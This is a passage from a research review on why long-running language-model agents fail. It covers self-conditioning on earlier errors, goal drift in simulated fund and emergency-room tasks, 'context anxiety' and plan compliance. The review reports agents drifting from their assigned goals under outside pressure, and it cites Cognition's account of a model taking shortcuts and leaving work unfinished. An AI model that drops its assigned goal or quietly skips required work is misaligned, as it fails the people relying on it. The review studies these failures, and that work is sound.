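Measurements from 2026 suggest that the problem persists. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) studied long answers made up of many small, checkable claims. Models were more accurate near the beginning, and those that had been right so far usually stayed right. The researchers then varied the length of the preceding answer while holding its share of correct claims fixed. Accuracy still fell as the text got longer, so length itself lowers accuracy, as in Sinha's experiment.

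*LongDS-Bench* (2026) found a similar decline in data analysis tasks, where each question builds on earlier results. Models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were less accurate later in the tasks and on questions that depended on more of the earlier turns. This is weaker evidence about the effect of length, because later questions may be more demanding.

Some long runs do not deteriorate. *Odysseys* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on long website tasks. Raising the limit from 100 steps to 200 on hard tasks increased its score from 44.5% to 76.5%. Its efficiency score hardly changed, so the agent was still doing useful work late in the run. With a limit of 100 steps, many of these runs would have looked like failures of the model.

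The same agent could still fail to finish its task. When asked to plan a birthday weekend in New York, it spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates and looking for baseball games. The extra room let it gather more information, but it used all 200 steps without writing the plan.

### Conversations that do not recover

A long history can also mislead a model when it contains the model's earlier attempt at the same problem. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) reported that models that take a wrong turn in a conversation do not recover. An agent that does this may keep repairing a bad answer when it would do better to start again.

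*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traced most failures in such conversations to the model's own previous replies. Some replies contained errors that the model carried forward, while others misled it after new information arrived. The researchers had GPT-4o rate how closely each final answer followed the reply before it. Most followed it closely, and bad replies had as much influence as good ones, so the model was not keeping only the parts that were still valid.

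Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested the effect by putting failed attempts into the context. This reduced performance by 10–20% across 11 models and eight reasoning tasks, and the new answers tended to contain errors with a structure similar to those in the failed attempts. The effect remained even when a model was told that the attempt was wrong or correctly recognised this itself.

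These results suggest that the benefit of thinking in the running-total task may not extend to other tasks. In that task, a model can ignore a wrong total and concentrate on the next update. When the history contains a failed solution to the same problem, the model has a whole argument it can follow, so reasoning about it may lead the model to repeat the error. Cheng and colleagues reduced the effect by removing misleading material and by training models to fall back on a fresh attempt, but neither method restored full performance.

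Being able to solve a problem may do little to protect a model from the effect of earlier wrong answers. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared models' accuracy on spatial puzzles with and without two earlier wrong answers in the conversation. For GPT-4.1, success on a puzzle without the wrong answers hardly predicted success with them (a correlation of 0.13, where 1 means the puzzles ranked identically). The correlation was higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73). These correlations measure whether the same puzzles remained relatively easy for a model, not how much its accuracy fell.

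### A trader with two goals

An agent can carry out each action competently and still copy the wrong goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift by putting agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. An agent's assigned goal might be to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each quarter, it receives a budget and a list of stocks, and uses tools to check emissions and to buy or sell. The most profitable stocks have high emissions, so the agent cannot minimise emissions and maximise profit at once.

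The researchers measured drift by comparing the share of the budget an agent invested in the right kind of stock with the share the same model invested in an undisturbed run. An agent that invested 80% correctly in the undisturbed run and 60% in the test had a drift score of 0.2. In one version, agents received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal but never told them to change. All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. A prompt that emphatically told them to pursue that goal alone greatly reduced the drift.

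In another version, the agent had instructions to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then switch to minimising emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. Profit was therefore an instrumental goal, a temporary means to the assigned one. The agent had to check the fund's size itself and notice when to switch.

Most models drifted more after a longer first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks after the switch, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few stocks it should have sold. Failing to sell was the more common form of drift across the models. Keeping a stock requires no new decision, and neither does leaving part of a coding task unfinished.

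### Distance or imitation?

After a long first phase, the assigned goal is far back in the context, which also contains many examples of the agent pursuing something else. Either could lead the agent to abandon that goal, and Arike and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations.

The researchers first replaced the profit phase of the agent's history with a single message of the same length, made of one repeated token. This kept the goal equally far back but left no past behaviour to copy. Drift fell sharply in almost every case, so distance alone could not explain most of it.

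They then restored the user's messages from the profit phase but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with a meaningless sentence. If the agent tended to copy its past replies, it would produce more nonsense and fail to buy the right stocks. Drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. The models that drifted most here also tended to have drifted most in the original experiment, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant. The researchers call the result "only suggestive evidence".

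An agent that copies nonsense gets a high drift score because it stops using its tools, not because it starts pursuing profit. The experiment therefore shows that a model may imitate a useless pattern, but it does not reproduce the way one goal displaces another.

The researchers also swapped histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history than from its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had never bought the wrong stocks when continuing from its own history, but it began to when it continued from GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences were not statistically significant either. A large gap between the models remained after the swap, so drift seemed to depend on both the history and the model.

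### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents had to maximise profit while emails and news pressed them to reduce emissions. Over 30 quarters, GPT-4o mini drifted, but the newer models essentially did not.

The researchers then let newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued to drift. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the correct goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the correct goal. When the inherited record also included a change of goals after 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten more quarters.

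Many of the other models spent new money correctly in that test but kept the wrong stocks. Confusion about the instructions may explain some of these failures. GPT-5 mini had trouble recovering from the inherited record with a weaker prompt, but it recovered consistently once the prompt said clearly that the budget included stocks the fund already held. A failure that disappears after such a clarification is poor evidence that the model had adopted another goal.

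In this simulation, an agent that drifts receives messages praising its change of direction. A new agent that inherits the record therefore reads examples of drift together with signs that people at the fund approve. The experiment cannot separate the effect of imitation on the inherited drift from the effect of this apparent approval.

Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own histories. After a model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to reducing emissions and did not announce the change. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The thinking version of Claude usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. The effect can therefore occur even when the history is the model's own.

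Drift also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agents had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while the messages they received favoured the sickest. After taking over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, most of the newer models recovered, and only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is less likely to confuse the models than managing investments. The simulations' different lengths or the models' preferences about the two goals could also explain the result.

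### From artificial histories to real work

Changing only the history an agent reads can show that the history causes a failure, but not how often real agents fail for this reason. In real use, the shop's agent would usually see its own plausible mistakes instead of random false totals. It would also see error messages and test results that might help it correct those mistakes.

A model's own mistakes may also be harder to fix than invented ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to correct them. The training did not significantly improve performance, even on simple tasks. The models were much worse at correcting their own errors than the inserted ones, and they often repeated a mistake even after noticing it. An experiment with injected errors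 could therefore underestimate how hard recovery is in real work. It could also overestimate the danger if real errors are rarer or come with clear feedback.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, using other researchers' notes on failed runs. They estimated that about 20% of failures in GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% in ALFWorld, the household simulation. Typically, the agent repeated an unsuccessful action or built on a false account of its progress. But an agent may also repeat a bad search because it has no better idea, so showing that the earlier search caused the later one would require a second run from a corrected history.

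Counts of repeated actions have the same problem. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), 28% of GPT-6 Astra's commands repeated an earlier one during the first 40 steps of tasks that involved rebuilding software, compared with 50% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also did better on these tasks, but repetition isn't always a fault, since it makes sense for an agent to run the same tests after every edit.

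Researchers could test whether the laboratory results apply to ordinary work by saving a real agent's state just after a mistake and continuing from it many times. Some continuations would keep the mistake in the history, and others would replace it with a correct action while leaving the files and remaining budget the same. If the corrected history led to fewer new errors, self-conditioning would be a good explanation for that failure. If it made no difference, the agent was probably struggling with the task itself.

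### Whether imitation is a habit

The evidence on self-conditioning fits a trained tendency better than a capacity limit. A model that makes mistakes after reading a faulty history can do the same update correctly after reading a clean one. Changing what the harness shows the model recovers much of the lost accuracy without teaching it a new skill. The effect of length is harder to classify, because shortening the history works for a running total but not for a task that depends on everything in a long text.

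Training can also weaken the imitation. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that agents pay strong attention to their previous responses and treat them like worked examples. In the same situation, an agent with a longer history imitated itself more than one with a shorter history. The researchers paired responses produced with longer and shorter histories and trained models to prefer the less imitative one. This reduced imitation and improved performance in eight agent environments and a research task.

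"Habit" is a reasonable name for this general tendency to continue a pattern, but it can mislead. People form habits by repeating an action, whereas repetition during a run leaves the model's weights unchanged. Each repetition only adds another example to the text, and that example stops influencing the model when the harness removes it. The tendency is also useful because it lets a model learn a new format or task from a few examples in a prompt.

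The name also doesn't identify the cause of a particular shortcut. Suppose the shop's agent has fixed nine bugs without writing a reproduction test and skips the test for the tax bug too. It may be copying the previous nine fixes, or training may have taught it to skip such tests. The engineer could rerun the tenth task with a history in which the first nine fixes included tests. If the agent then wrote one, its earlier omissions probably contributed to the shortcut. The engineer could also rerun the task with no earlier fixes in the history. If the agent still skipped the test, copying earlier fixes could not be the whole explanation.

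## Experiments that change how much room an agent believes it has

An agent may stop early because its context window is nearly full, or because it wrongly expects the window to fill before it can finish. A wrong expectation doesn't reduce the agent's skills, so correcting it should lead the agent to do the work it would have skipped. Researchers can test this by changing how much room a model appears to have while keeping the real amount the same. A model's "belief" here is whatever estimate of its room guides its actions.

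### A larger window with the same cap

The term "context anxiety" comes from *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), in which the company Cognition describes adapting its programming agent to a new model. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated that it was near the end of its context window, it summarised its progress and moved faster to finish the task. It sometimes took shortcuts or left work incomplete even though it had plenty of room left. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

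Cognition first told the model to keep working. Instructions at the start of the prompt were not enough, so the engineers repeated them at the end. They also enabled a test version of the model with a 1-million-token window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally and no longer took the shortcuts.

This resembles an experiment on belief because the usable room stayed at 200,000 tokens and only the apparent room grew. The trick should not have helped if long histories were causing the shortcuts, since the history could still get as long as before, or if the model lacked the skill to finish. Anthropic also reports that the same model wrapped up early near its limit, which supports Cognition's description.

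But Cognition gives no figures for how often the model took shortcuts with each window, and does not say whether it ran the same tasks with both. The engineers were rebuilding other parts of Devin at the time, so the test version may have differed from the ordinary one in more than window size. They also do not report asking the model for its estimate again under the larger window, which would have shown whether its belief had changed.

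Some of the model's behavior near its limit may have been sensible. It made fewer tool calls at once and wrote more notes to itself, which is useful if the harness is about to compact the history. But the notes sometimes left out important details, and Cognition occasionally saw the agent spend more tokens on summaries than on the problem.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) describes a more careful design for programming agents. Every agent works under the same enforced token cap, but only some receive a sentence announcing it. Others receive a neutral sentence with the same number of tokens as a placebo, in case adding any sentence changes the agent's behaviour. The hypothesis is that announcing the cap will reduce waste without lowering the number of tasks solved. Reproducing Cognition's trick would require another group that is told the cap is larger than it is.

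### Two quantities to misjudge

An agent can finish a task if the number of tokens it still needs, N, is no greater than the number it has left, R. If it acts on estimates of N and R, it will stop when its estimate of N is greater than its estimate of R.

Suppose the shop's agent needs 50,000 more tokens (N) and has 80,000 left (R). It would stop by mistake if it judged N correctly but thought R was 10,000, the kind of error Cognition described. It would also stop by mistake if it knew R but thought N was 100,000. A token counter in the prompt would correct only the error about R. Research on the size of N began with a dispute over a children's puzzle.

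### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A simple rule solves the puzzle, but the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. That is 255 moves for 8 disks, 1,023 for 10 and 4,095 for 12, so a model that knows the rule still has to write a very long answer.

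In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave this and three other puzzles to models that reason before answering, and allowed most of them up to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles got hard enough. The models spent more tokens on thinking as the puzzles got harder, but near the point where accuracy collapsed they began to spend fewer, although most were far below their limits. This drop in thinking tokens was largest for OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues saw it as a sign of a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

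Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the models were abbreviating their answers. In one replication, a model started listing moves, then wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". At about 10 tokens per move, the answer for 12 disks takes some 41,000 tokens and fits under a cap of 64,000, but the answer for 13 disks doesn't. Most models failed before 9 disks, where the answer takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen therefore accepted that the models had stopped well before any real limit, and suggested that they misjudge how much they can write.

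Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for firm statistics. Writing such a program is a standard exercise, and the results show that the models can express the rule in code, but not that they could write out all 32,767 moves without a mistake.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues pointed out that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks and within the first 100 of 1,023 with 10 disks. If a model had only run out of room or chosen to stop, its list of moves would have been correct up to where it ended. So neither a real limit nor deliberate abbreviation explains these failures. A false belief about room could still have contributed if it led the models to think too little before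 they began.

Later tests also point to errors in carrying out the moves. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that no single reply had to be long. It still failed consistently from about 8 disks upward. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) shuffled the labels on ten disks, so that a memorised answer would be useless, and asked for progressively more of the solution's opening moves. Accuracy collapsed as it would if small random errors accumulated. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), the 30,000-token cap never cut off a model's reply.

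Models don't always reduce their effort on puzzles they can't solve. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini take turns, the pair began to struggle at 4 disks but kept generating tokens. In most trials, they made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

Another of Apple's puzzles shows how a model can be marked wrong for correctly stopping. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together. Lawsen noticed that the puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution, because the boat held only three people. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases but noted that most models had already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini reliably solved the solvable puzzles, even with 100 pairs and a boat for four.

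### Counting statements about lack of room

The people in this dispute could only guess how much room the models believed they had. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it. They gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles in nine sizes, from 2 to 12 disks, with 30 puzzles at each size, and obtained 1,585 usable runs. Other language models then checked the reasoning in each run for statements that the full answer would be too long to write out. The researchers classed failures with such a statement as "anxiety-driven" and other failures as "capability-driven".

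| Model | Failures with a statement about lack of room | Other failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 94.9% |

The low figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is surprising because the term "context anxiety" was coined to describe that model's behaviour. But writing out a puzzle in one reply is very different from a long programming session, so a model could have trouble with only one of them.

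Igbinedion and colleagues proposed that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a solution takes. They asked each model how many tokens its solution had used and divided the estimate by the true number. In runs with a statement about lack of room, models overestimated by about 24%. In the other runs, they underestimated by 19%.

The researchers also fitted a regression, which estimates how much accuracy differs between runs with and without such statements when the model and the number of disks are the same:

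accuracy = α + βC + model effect + disk effect,

where C indicates a statement about lack of room. The estimate for β was −0.153, so accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower in runs with a statement. Among correct answers, those with a statement used 2,323 more tokens, or about 54% more.

### Whether the expectation caused the failures

These results show that statements about lack of room go together with failure. They are weaker evidence that a false belief causes it.

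Some of the statements were probably true. The researchers estimate that a Claude model uses about 25 tokens per move, so the 4,095 moves for 12 disks would take about 102,000 tokens, but both Claude models were capped at 64,000. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined nearly all the 12-disk puzzles, the hardest in the set. Based on the paper's accuracy figures, these puzzles account for about a third of its failures, and they could make up almost half of the failures counted as anxiety-driven. DeepSeek R1 also declined nearly all the 12-disk puzzles. The moves would have taken about 53,000 tokens of its 60,000-token cap, leaving little for reasoning if reasoning counted toward the cap.

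The token estimate may be somewhat too high, since the paper also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 2% of the 12-disk puzzles. But a model that declines to write an answer close to or over its limit is not obviously mistaken. Declining at 8 or 10 disks, where the answer fits easily, would be the clearest misjudgement.

The token estimates don't show how long the model expected its answer to be, because the researchers asked for them after each run. They gave the model a finished solution and asked it to count the tokens, which measures how well it judges the length of a text in front of it. Abandoned runs may also leave shorter answers, and models may overcount short texts and undercount long ones.

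The reason a model gives may also not be the real one. A model that has lost track of the disks could write that the answer is too long because such remarks often accompany incomplete lists in its training text. The regression compares puzzles of the same size, but it does not show whether a run was already going wrong when the statement appeared. The extra length of correct answers is also hard to interpret, because a longer chain of reasoning has more places where such a remark could appear.

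Detection of these statements is also uncertain. In a sample of 50 runs, the judging models flagged 21% of the runs where human annotators saw no such statement and missed 20% of the runs where they saw one. The annotators themselves agreed only moderately. With so many false alarms, the small shares for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could consist entirely of errors.

A second task avoids the problem of answers that don't fit. The models had to find the shortest path through a grid, and even the largest grids needed at most about 7,000 tokens by the researchers' estimate, so almost any claim to lack room was false. Accuracy was again much lower in runs with such claims, though this comparison did not adjust for grid size. Correct answers with a claim were shorter than those without, whereas on the Tower of Hanoi they were longer. An explanation based on context anxiety would have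 to account for this reversal, although the paper treats the two tasks as showing similar patterns.

### Training on runs without such statements

Igbinedion and colleagues also tried to change the behaviour. They collected successful solutions from several models, including stronger ones, and kept only those whose reasoning contained no statement about lack of room. They then trained a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, to reproduce that reasoning. They trained a control version on the same amount of unfiltered reasoning from successful solutions. They trained the filtered version on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on puzzles with odd numbers to see whether the training carried over.

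| Task | Before training | After filtered training | After unfiltered training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 3 disks | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| Hanoi, 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Path, 5 × 5 grid | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| Path, 7 × 7 grid | 0% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Path, 9 × 9 grid | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The filtered training roughly halved the share of runs in which the model said it lacked room, from 28% to 12% with 5 disks and from 63% to 34% with 7 disks. This took only light further training, which suggests that the model had learned the tendency in training.

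The effect on accuracy was much smaller. If each figure comes from 30 puzzles, as the percentages suggest, the trained model solved two more puzzles at 5 disks and one more at 7. At 7 disks, the statements about room disappeared from nearly a third of the runs, yet almost all the runs still failed. The trained model wrote up to 38,000 tokens of reasoning before getting the wrong answer. The statements seem to have accompanied most of these failures without causing them.

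The training may also have taught the model a better method. Some of the successful examples came from stronger models, and copying their reasoning could improve a weaker model regardless of what those models wrote about length. On the 5 × 5 grids, unfiltered training produced 20 of the 27 percentage points gained, so only 7 depended on the filter.

The control does show that the filter mattered at 5 disks, where the unfiltered version did far worse than the original model. The unfiltered version could have learned to give up from its examples, or filtering could have changed which models and methods the examples came from. Researchers could separate these explanations by training two versions on the same reasoning, with only the statements about how much room is left deleted for one of them.

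### Compacting early with a usage gauge

On the Tower of Hanoi, a model has to judge for itself how much room it has. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) gave models a live display of how much of their context they had used. They used a harness called NOOA, which also lets the model compact its own history by choosing a range of past events and replacing it with a summary. The model can retrieve the original events later.

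The experiments ran four models on two benchmarks, with context budgets from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. In OfficeQA Pro v2, an agent answers 90 questions about US federal finances by searching a large collection of documents. In MLE-bench Lite, it enters 22 machine-learning competitions. For comparison, the same models worked in a conventional setup, in which the harness automatically compacted the history once it filled 80% of the budget.

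The researchers normally told models that controlled their own context to consider compacting only after using 85% of the budget. They then removed this instruction and recorded how full the context was when each model first compacted. In a separate analysis with a 64,000-token budget, they recorded what each model did after a warning that the context was nearly full.

| Model | First compaction with the instruction | First compaction without it | Response to the warning |
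|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | About 84% full (128,000 budget) | 29% full | Compacted at once in 49% of cases |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83% full (256,000 budget) | 40% full | Inspected its history first in 46% of cases |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Close to 85% full | Changed less than Kimi and DeepSeek | Read the tool's documentation before compacting in 69% of cases |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Almost never compacted | 16% full (128,000 budget) | Gave an answer in most cases |

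Compacting at 29% of a 128,000-token budget leaves about 91,000 tokens unused. One sentence was enough to delay compaction, so Kimi's early compaction is unlikely to reflect a limit on what it can do. Kimi probably also knew how much room it had left, because the display showed it. These models seem to prefer keeping their context short, and Devoto and colleagues suggest that training penalties on long runs may be the reason.

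Kimi and DeepSeek lost accuracy when they compacted early. With budgets of 128,000 tokens or more and no timing instruction, they scored about 8 points lower than with automatic compaction, or about seven of the 90 questions. The two setups also differ in who requests and writes the summary, so timing may not explain the whole drop. GPT and Opus showed no comparable change, even though Opus compacted earliest.

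With a small budget, agents sometimes scored much higher when they managed their own context. At 32,000 tokens, GPT scored 56% on the document questions when it managed its own context and 21% when the harness did. Kimi scored only slightly higher when it was in control, 43% against 41%, but it processed 41% fewer input tokens. An agent that compacts its context before it has to may be working efficiently, so unused budget is not by itself evidence of a fault.

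Claude Opus 5.5 compacted in only 4% of tasks overall, compared with 42–53% for the other models, and usually responded to the warning by finishing. With small budgets, it scored lower than it did with automatic compaction. It may have answered too soon, but it may also have lost evidence by not compacting, because the harness deleted the oldest events when a request exceeded the budget. Researchers could test the first explanation by resuming those runs with a larger budget and checking whether further work changed the answers.

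### Three behaviours under one name

Devoto and colleagues call early compaction "context anxiety" and credit the term to Igbinedion and colleagues, who credit it to Cognition. The three groups use the term for different behaviours.

| Source | Behaviour | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Rushing or leaving work unfinished near a supposed limit | Engineers' observations during long programming sessions |
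| Igbinedion and colleagues | Claiming that an answer won't fit, often while giving up | Statements in the model's reasoning |
| Devoto and colleagues | Compacting the history while plenty of room remains | How full the context is at the first compaction |

An agent can show any of these behaviours without the others. Kimi K3 compacted early and then kept working. The Opus runs that ended after a warning look more like what Cognition described, although Devoto and colleagues do not use the term for them. A model might also rush without mentioning a limit, and the method of Igbinedion and colleagues would miss this.

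The remedies also differ. Making the context window appear larger helped Cognition, but it has no obvious use for a model that already has access to its remaining room and tends to keep its history short. An instruction to wait until the window was 85% full delayed compaction, but it would not help a model that wrongly believes it has reached that point. A claim that a change "reduces context anxiety" should therefore specify which behaviour the change reduced.

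### Whether agents can forecast what they need

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' forecasts of the remaining work tend to be too low, the opposite of what we would expect if agents stop early because they overestimate N. The researchers first let an agent complete a task without a budget limit and recorded every step. They then returned to each point in the recording, showed the same model the history and the amount used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. Because the researchers asked only during the replay, the questions used none of the agent's own tokens.

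The experiments used five models: GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The tasks were solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, answering questions that required several searches, fixing software bugs from SWE-bench, and managing money, time and storage space in a simulated warehouse. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the model underestimated what it still needed more often than it overestimated it.

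The forecasts were also imprecise. On the software bugs, the predicted range contained the true remaining amount 6.5% to 44.3% of the time, depending on the model. The highest rate on any task was 50.2%, for Gemini in the warehouse. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at judging whether a task was still achievable, with a correlation of about 0.35.

In runs that eventually failed, models still judged the task achievable more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run. Stopping each run when the model first declared the task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of those tasks were still achievable.

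An agent that underestimates N should run out of room more often than it stops too soon. Such underestimates are hard to reconcile with a general tendency to overestimate the work, but they are compatible with Cognition's report, which concerned how much room remained. They also match part of the Tower of Hanoi data, where models underestimated the length of their solutions in runs without a statement about lack of room. Overestimation may occur only in certain models or on tasks with very long answers. Since Lin and colleagues asked for forecasts only during a replay, nobody knows whether the agents would have used these estimates to decide when to stop.

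Training improved a small model's judgment of whether a task was achievable more than it improved the model's predicted ranges. Qwen2.5-7B judched correctly whether a Sokoban task was achievable 25.5% of the time before training and about 90% of the time after training on examples. Lin and colleagues conclude that it already had this ability and needed only to learn how to express it. Its predicted ranges contained the true amount 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after training on examples followed by reinforcement learning. On a new task, small models kept only 17–36% of the score they had gained on the training task, so a harness cannot yet rely on a model's forecast in unfamiliar work.

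In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had a budget of 5 million tokens to turn a language model's skill at a task into something cheaper to run. Many used up the budget before submitting a result, and the harness stopped them. When the researchers let those agents continue, some improved substantially, so poor budget tracking had lowered their scores. Most still did worse than the language model working on the task directly, and other agents submitted poor solutions without reaching the limit.

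## Studies that compare an agent's plan with its actions

An agent might leave out part of its plan for reasons other than misjudging how much room it has left. Researchers measure how often agents do this by comparing plans with records of complete runs, mostly on tasks involving software bugs, websites and office tools. These studies are closer to real use than experiments with invented histories, but they make causes harder to identify, because a hard task may lead an agent both to depart from its plan and to fail.

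### A score for following the plan

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 runs of the SWE-agent harness on real software bugs. They kept the harness the same and varied the model and the plan in its prompt. The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a small coding model.

A program assigned each action to a phase of the plan. Reading files counted as navigation, and editing the code counted as patching. A new test counted as reproduction if the agent wrote it before its first edit, and as validation if it wrote it afterwards. Running the project's existing tests counted as outside the plan.

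The compliance score combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

- Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that appear at least once in the run.
- Order is the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned sequence, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- Fidelity is the number of phases in the plan, divided by the number of different phases found in the plan and the run together.

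The score is their geometric mean:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

Suppose the online shop's agent reads the code, edits the tax calculation and submits the patch without writing any test. It carried out two of the four phases, so coverage is 0.5. Those two are in the right sequence, so order is 2/4, or 0.5. The agent did nothing outside the plan, so fidelity is 1. The score is the cube root of their product, 0.25, which is about 0.63.

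A missing phase lowers both coverage and order, whereas an extra phase lowers only fidelity. An agent that completes all four phases and also runs the shop's existing tests scores 0.93 (the cube root of 4/5), although running those tests is good practice. Trying to reproduce the bug before reading the relevant code lowers the score by a similar amount, to 0.91. The score measures how far the agent departs from the plan, regardless of whether the departure does any harm.

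### Eight versions of the plan

When given the standard plan, Devstral-small followed its phases in order but added others. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but often omitted phases or changed their order, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least.

Liu and colleagues conclude that following the plan helped every agent, but their comparison of successful and failed runs doesn't support this for every model. Successful runs had significantly higher plan-following scores only for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-5 mini, failed runs scored slightly higher, probably because it kept closer to the plan on harder bugs. Even a clear difference could mislead, because an agent that gets stuck may never reach the validation step, and its low score would then be a result of the failure.

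The researchers tested seven alternative plans on 497 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. Changing the plan gives better evidence because the researchers chose which version each run received.

| Change to the plan | Effect on bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| No plan | Fell for all four models, slightly for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and most for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reproduction removed | Fell for all four models |
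| Validation removed | Fell sharply for GPT-5 mini, slightly for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests run at the start and end | Fell slightly for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, more for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change except for DeepSeek-R1, which did much worse |
| Patch moved before reproduction | Fell moderately for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, rose from 191 to 196 for DeepSeek-V3 |
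| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Rose for all four models |

Without a plan, the two DeepSeek models mostly just read and patched code. Removing the plan hurt DeepSeek-R1 the most even though it had followed the plan least, so a plan can apparently help an agent that carries out only part of it.

Liu and colleagues also found that agents did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. DeepSeek-R1's results exaggerate this effect. The model wrote its tool calls as plain text in 349 runs when the plan left out reproduction, and in 413 runs when the plan merely asked for a summary at the end. The harness stopped all of these runs, so they reveal little about the value of the reproduction or summary phase. The failures weren't caused by an inability to call tools either, since DeepSeek-R1 called them well enough to fix bugs under the standard plan.

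The pattern also appears in Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini. Both did almost as well without a plan as with the standard one, but clearly worse with a plan that left out reproduction. They reproduced bugs less consistently under that plan than with no plan. Listing only the other three phases seems to have discouraged them from adding reproduction themselves.

When the plan placed reproduction after the patch, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. The general labelling rule counts any new test written after an edit as validation rather than reproduction. Unless the researchers changed the rule for this plan, an agent that followed it exactly could not have received a perfect score.

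Reminders of the plan helped all four models fix more bugs, but they raised the compliance score only for DeepSeek-V3. The reminders may have brought the agents back from irrelevant searches, as Liu and colleagues suggest, but repeating the bug report might have worked as well. Comparing the two would show whether the plan itself mattered.

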